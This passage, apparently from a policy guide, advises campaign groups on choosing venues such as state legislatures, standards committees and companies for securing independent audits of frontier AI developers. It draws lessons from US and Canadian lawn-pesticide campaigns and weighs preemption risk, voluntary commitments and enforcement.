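| Cost in $ millions | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | **0.32** | **0.22** | **0.19** |

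For the legislature, the calculation is 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 6 ÷ 2 = 0.324 years, so each $1 million buys, on average, nearly four months of fully binding audits across the whole industry. The same amount buys 2.7 months through the standards committee and 2.3 months through the company. The state law covers a large share of developers because, as Mondaq points out, such laws apply to any developer whose models the state's residents can use. The example sets this share at 0.8 rather than 1 because some foreign developers might not comply.

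If Congress overrides the state law after two years instead of six, the legislature's score drops to 0.11, or 1.3 months, and it falls from first place to last. The legislature beats the standards committee only if the law lasts more than about four years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block new state audit duties, although Lori Trahan's redraft would let stricter state laws stand. In a December debate that Keith reported, none of the three panellists predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Only years in which the audit duty applies should count. Illinois's audits start in 2028, so an override in early 2029 would allow about one year of audits.

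The chance that a venue will act without a campaign can matter just as much. The six companies in the White House accord are already due to hire external auditors, and Reuters reports that they also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. A campaign for any kind of outside audit at one of these companies would now add little. If it raises the chance of an audit by 0.05 instead of 0.30, the company's score drops to 0.03. The group would do better to ask for the deeper access that a level 2 audit requires.

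The scores are less precise than they look because errors in the inputs multiply. If the first four inputs are each 50 percent too high, the score is about five times too high, so the gap between 3.9 and 2.7 months is too small to matter. The formula is more useful for finding the input that would change the decision, such as how long a state law will survive, so that the group can investigate it. The formula ignores how a win in one venue affects the chances in another.

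### What opponents can do next

Opponents can shop for venues too. Pralle's *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change* compares campaigns against lawn pesticides in the United States and Canada. Both won a ruling from their country's highest court that towns could regulate the chemicals, but the American campaign then stalled while the Canadian one spread.

The American ruling came in June 1991, after a small Wisconsin town defended its ordinance in court. The pesticide industry had created a lobbying group that February. A month after the ruling, 180 companies and organisations formed a coalition and began asking state legislatures to forbid local pesticide rules. Twenty states forbade them in 1992 and 1993, and the total eventually reached 41. The campaigners had no comparable national coalition, and one of them, Shawnee Hoover of Beyond Pesticides, said that "we couldn't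 be in all places at once".

The town of Hudson, Quebec, restricted lawn pesticides on private land in 1991. At least 21 Quebec municipalities had copied it by the end of 1995, and campaigners then built a national network of 75 organisations. When the Canadian Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2001, they were ready to use the decision in other provinces. About 70 municipalities had restrictions by spring 2005.

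Pralle attributes the different outcomes largely to which side was better organised when the courts ruled. The Canadian industry was also smaller, and a comparison of two countries cannot fully separate these causes. Still, the American case shows that a court victory can achieve little if opponents are stronger in the venue they turn to next.

An AI group considering a state audit law should therefore ask who would represent it in Congress, in court and before the regulator once the law passed. It should also check the bill for clauses that rule out other venues. Illinois's law reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That probably matters little to audit campaigners, since a city could hardly audit a frontier developer, but it might matter to groups that want other things from local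 governments.

Pralle (2006) warns in *The “Mouse That Roared”* that moving to a new venue, or venue shopping, sometimes backfires on the group that tries it. If a campaign seems likely to provoke a stricter federal ban on state rules, it could lower the group's chance of success.

### From a voluntary promise to a law

A campaign can first seek voluntary commitments from companies, then ask legislators to make them compulsory. The first step takes few resources and shows that the practice is workable. Companies that already follow the practice have less reason to oppose a law requiring it and may want their rivals to bear the same cost. California's SB 53 partly followed this path by turning some existing practices into legal duties.

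Officials may treat the promise as a reason not to legislate, or copy its weakest version. The June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models shows how a voluntary scheme can be weakened before it starts. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model and the final order gave it 30. Companies had pushed for 14, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the order a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough".

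When a group that takes this route welcomes the promise, it should also say publicly what law it wants next and by when. For audits, the accord's deadlines provide an early test. If the companies miss them, campaigners can argue that only a law will work, and if the companies meet them, that a law would be easy to obey.

### From one state to a national model

A state law can become a national model if other states copy it or companies follow it everywhere. For example, the second town to regulate lawn pesticides could copy the first town's text and cite it as an example. Tom Delaney, an American lawn-care lobbyist, described the danger to his industry: "The first one is always the worst because it can be duplicated".

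AI legislation has already spread this way from California to New York and Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three laws share nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, and that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". A group that loses a clause in the first state can try again in the third, as audit campaigners did in Illinois. By then, legislators have less left to argue about.

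States that copy a law also copy its weaknesses. Once three large states use the same $500 million revenue threshold, a fourth that wants to cover smaller developers has to justify setting a lower one. And the more states adopt a law, the stronger the companies' case for a single federal one. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act as combining independent audits with a uniform national standard. Campaigners who choose this order should decide early whether they would give up future state laws in exchange for a federal audit duty.

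### From a statute to a technical committee

Legislators often leave the details to experts. Illinois's AI safety law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An opinion article in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist", with no licence or disciplinary board. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules and can hire AI experts, but they would still have to turn that expertise into a recognised auditing method. Specialist AI evaluators have the expertise, but many have research relationships with the companies they would audit.

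Whoever writes those standards will largely decide what the Illinois law achieves. Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA has suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's new law on verification organisations, wants countries and AI companies to create standards committees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere too.

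A group might join a standards committee after a statute passes, even if the committee was a poor choice before. Suppose the law makes auditors follow the committee's standard, which raises its bindingness in the invented scores from 0.3 to 0.9. The committee's overall score triples to 0.67, or about eight months per $1 million, and the committee moves from second place to first. But companies can make the same calculation and can usually send more experts.

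The committee may also turn a strict duty into a routine one. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares paid AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies and could go to a more compliant one if they disliked a rating. Brundage and colleagues propose, as one remedy, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from bad firms. Campaigners would have to ask a legislature for that power, because a standards committee cannot grant it.

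This order therefore works only if the group keeps money and staff for the second stage. It should identify its technical experts before the vote and find out when drafting will begin, since waiting until the public consultation may leave it too late to influence the draft.

### Whether to spread effort or concentrate it

It makes sense for a group to concentrate on one venue when a small effort would achieve almost nothing. The group may need a full-time lobbyist to follow a bill's late amendments, or an engineer who can attend a standards committee for years. Suppose spending $2 million in one state raises the chance of an audit law there by 15 percentage points. Spending $500,000 in each of four states is worse if it raises the chance by 2 points in each, for a total of 8, but better if it raises the chance by 6 points in each, for a total of 24.

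Campaigning in several venues also protects a campaign from a single veto and forces opponents to defend several places at once. This worked in Canada, where the pesticide industry had to fight town by town and each fight drew more press coverage. It worked less well for the American campaigners, who were scattered and had little coordination.

A coalition can get some of the benefits of both concentrating on one venue and working in several if each member focuses on one and shares drafts and information with the rest. A small group working alone should probably concentrate on one venue, but keep at least one contact in the venue where opponents are likely to go. The case for concentrating is somewhat stronger for frontier AI, because one large state's law can apply to nearly every developer, whereas a Canadian town's pesticide bylaw could protect only lawns in that town.

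### Signs of failure and when to move

| What goes wrong | Early signs | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents move the decision elsewhere | A bill in another venue would override the win; companies form a new coalition soon after losing | Send people to the new venue before the first fight ends |
| The coalition splits over a compromise | Members give different answers about the least they would accept; one negotiates alone | Agree on a minimum in writing before talks begin |
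| Access replaces results | Reports to funders count meetings; the asks become vaguer | Ask for a decision by a certain date, and leave if none comes |
| The win lacks enforcement | The text has no clear enforcer, budget or penalty; companies choose and pay their own auditors | Make enforcement part of the ask, or keep money for a second campaign |

Compromises can split either side. Hudson's bylaw exempted farms and gave golf courses five years to comply, which left lawn-care companies to fight it mostly alone. In Toronto, the industry formed a coalition that planned to raise $1 million a year, but it fell apart when the lawn-care companies accepted a partial ban. AI campaigners face similar offers. When the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June 2026, one safety group immediately said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft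 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Encode later welcomed the narrower FRONTIER Act. Such disagreement does little harm if the groups expected it, but sponsors can use it to present the most easily satisfied group as speaking for all of them.

Weak enforcement is the easiest flaw to spot in a law's text. Illinois's enforcement provisions are fairly strong. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a developer skips its first audit, and the state can charge large developers fees to cover its costs. The auditors' dependence on the companies that hire them is harder to fix.

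A campaign victory can also lose value even if the law stays the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues think parts of an audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. Campaigners may therefore need to ask for continuous monitoring, or at least a new review after each major release or serious incident.

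Before it starts, the group should set a date for stopping or moving to another venue, because it has less to defend at that point. It should base the decision on progress rather than final victory, since policy had not changed after four years on most of the American lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. In a legislature, the test might be whether a member has introduced the bill by the filing deadline and a committee has scheduled a hearing. In a standards committee, it might be whether a working draft includes the group's wording. For a company, it might be whether an auditor has the promised access before the next major model comes out.

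An election is a reason to score the venues again ahead of schedule. In November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices from Georgia to Texas. A group that dismissed those states in October might now find a sponsor for its bill there.

A venue that rejects a campaign may offer more later, once the campaign has made progress elsewhere. In 1994 Canadian pesticide campaigners asked the federal health minister to ban lawn chemicals nationally. The minister and provincial officials were unreceptive, so the campaigners concentrated on towns. In 2003, after dozens of towns had acted, the federal government announced a joint strategy with the provinces to reduce reliance on lawn pesticides. This was much weaker than a ban but more than the minister had offered in 1994.
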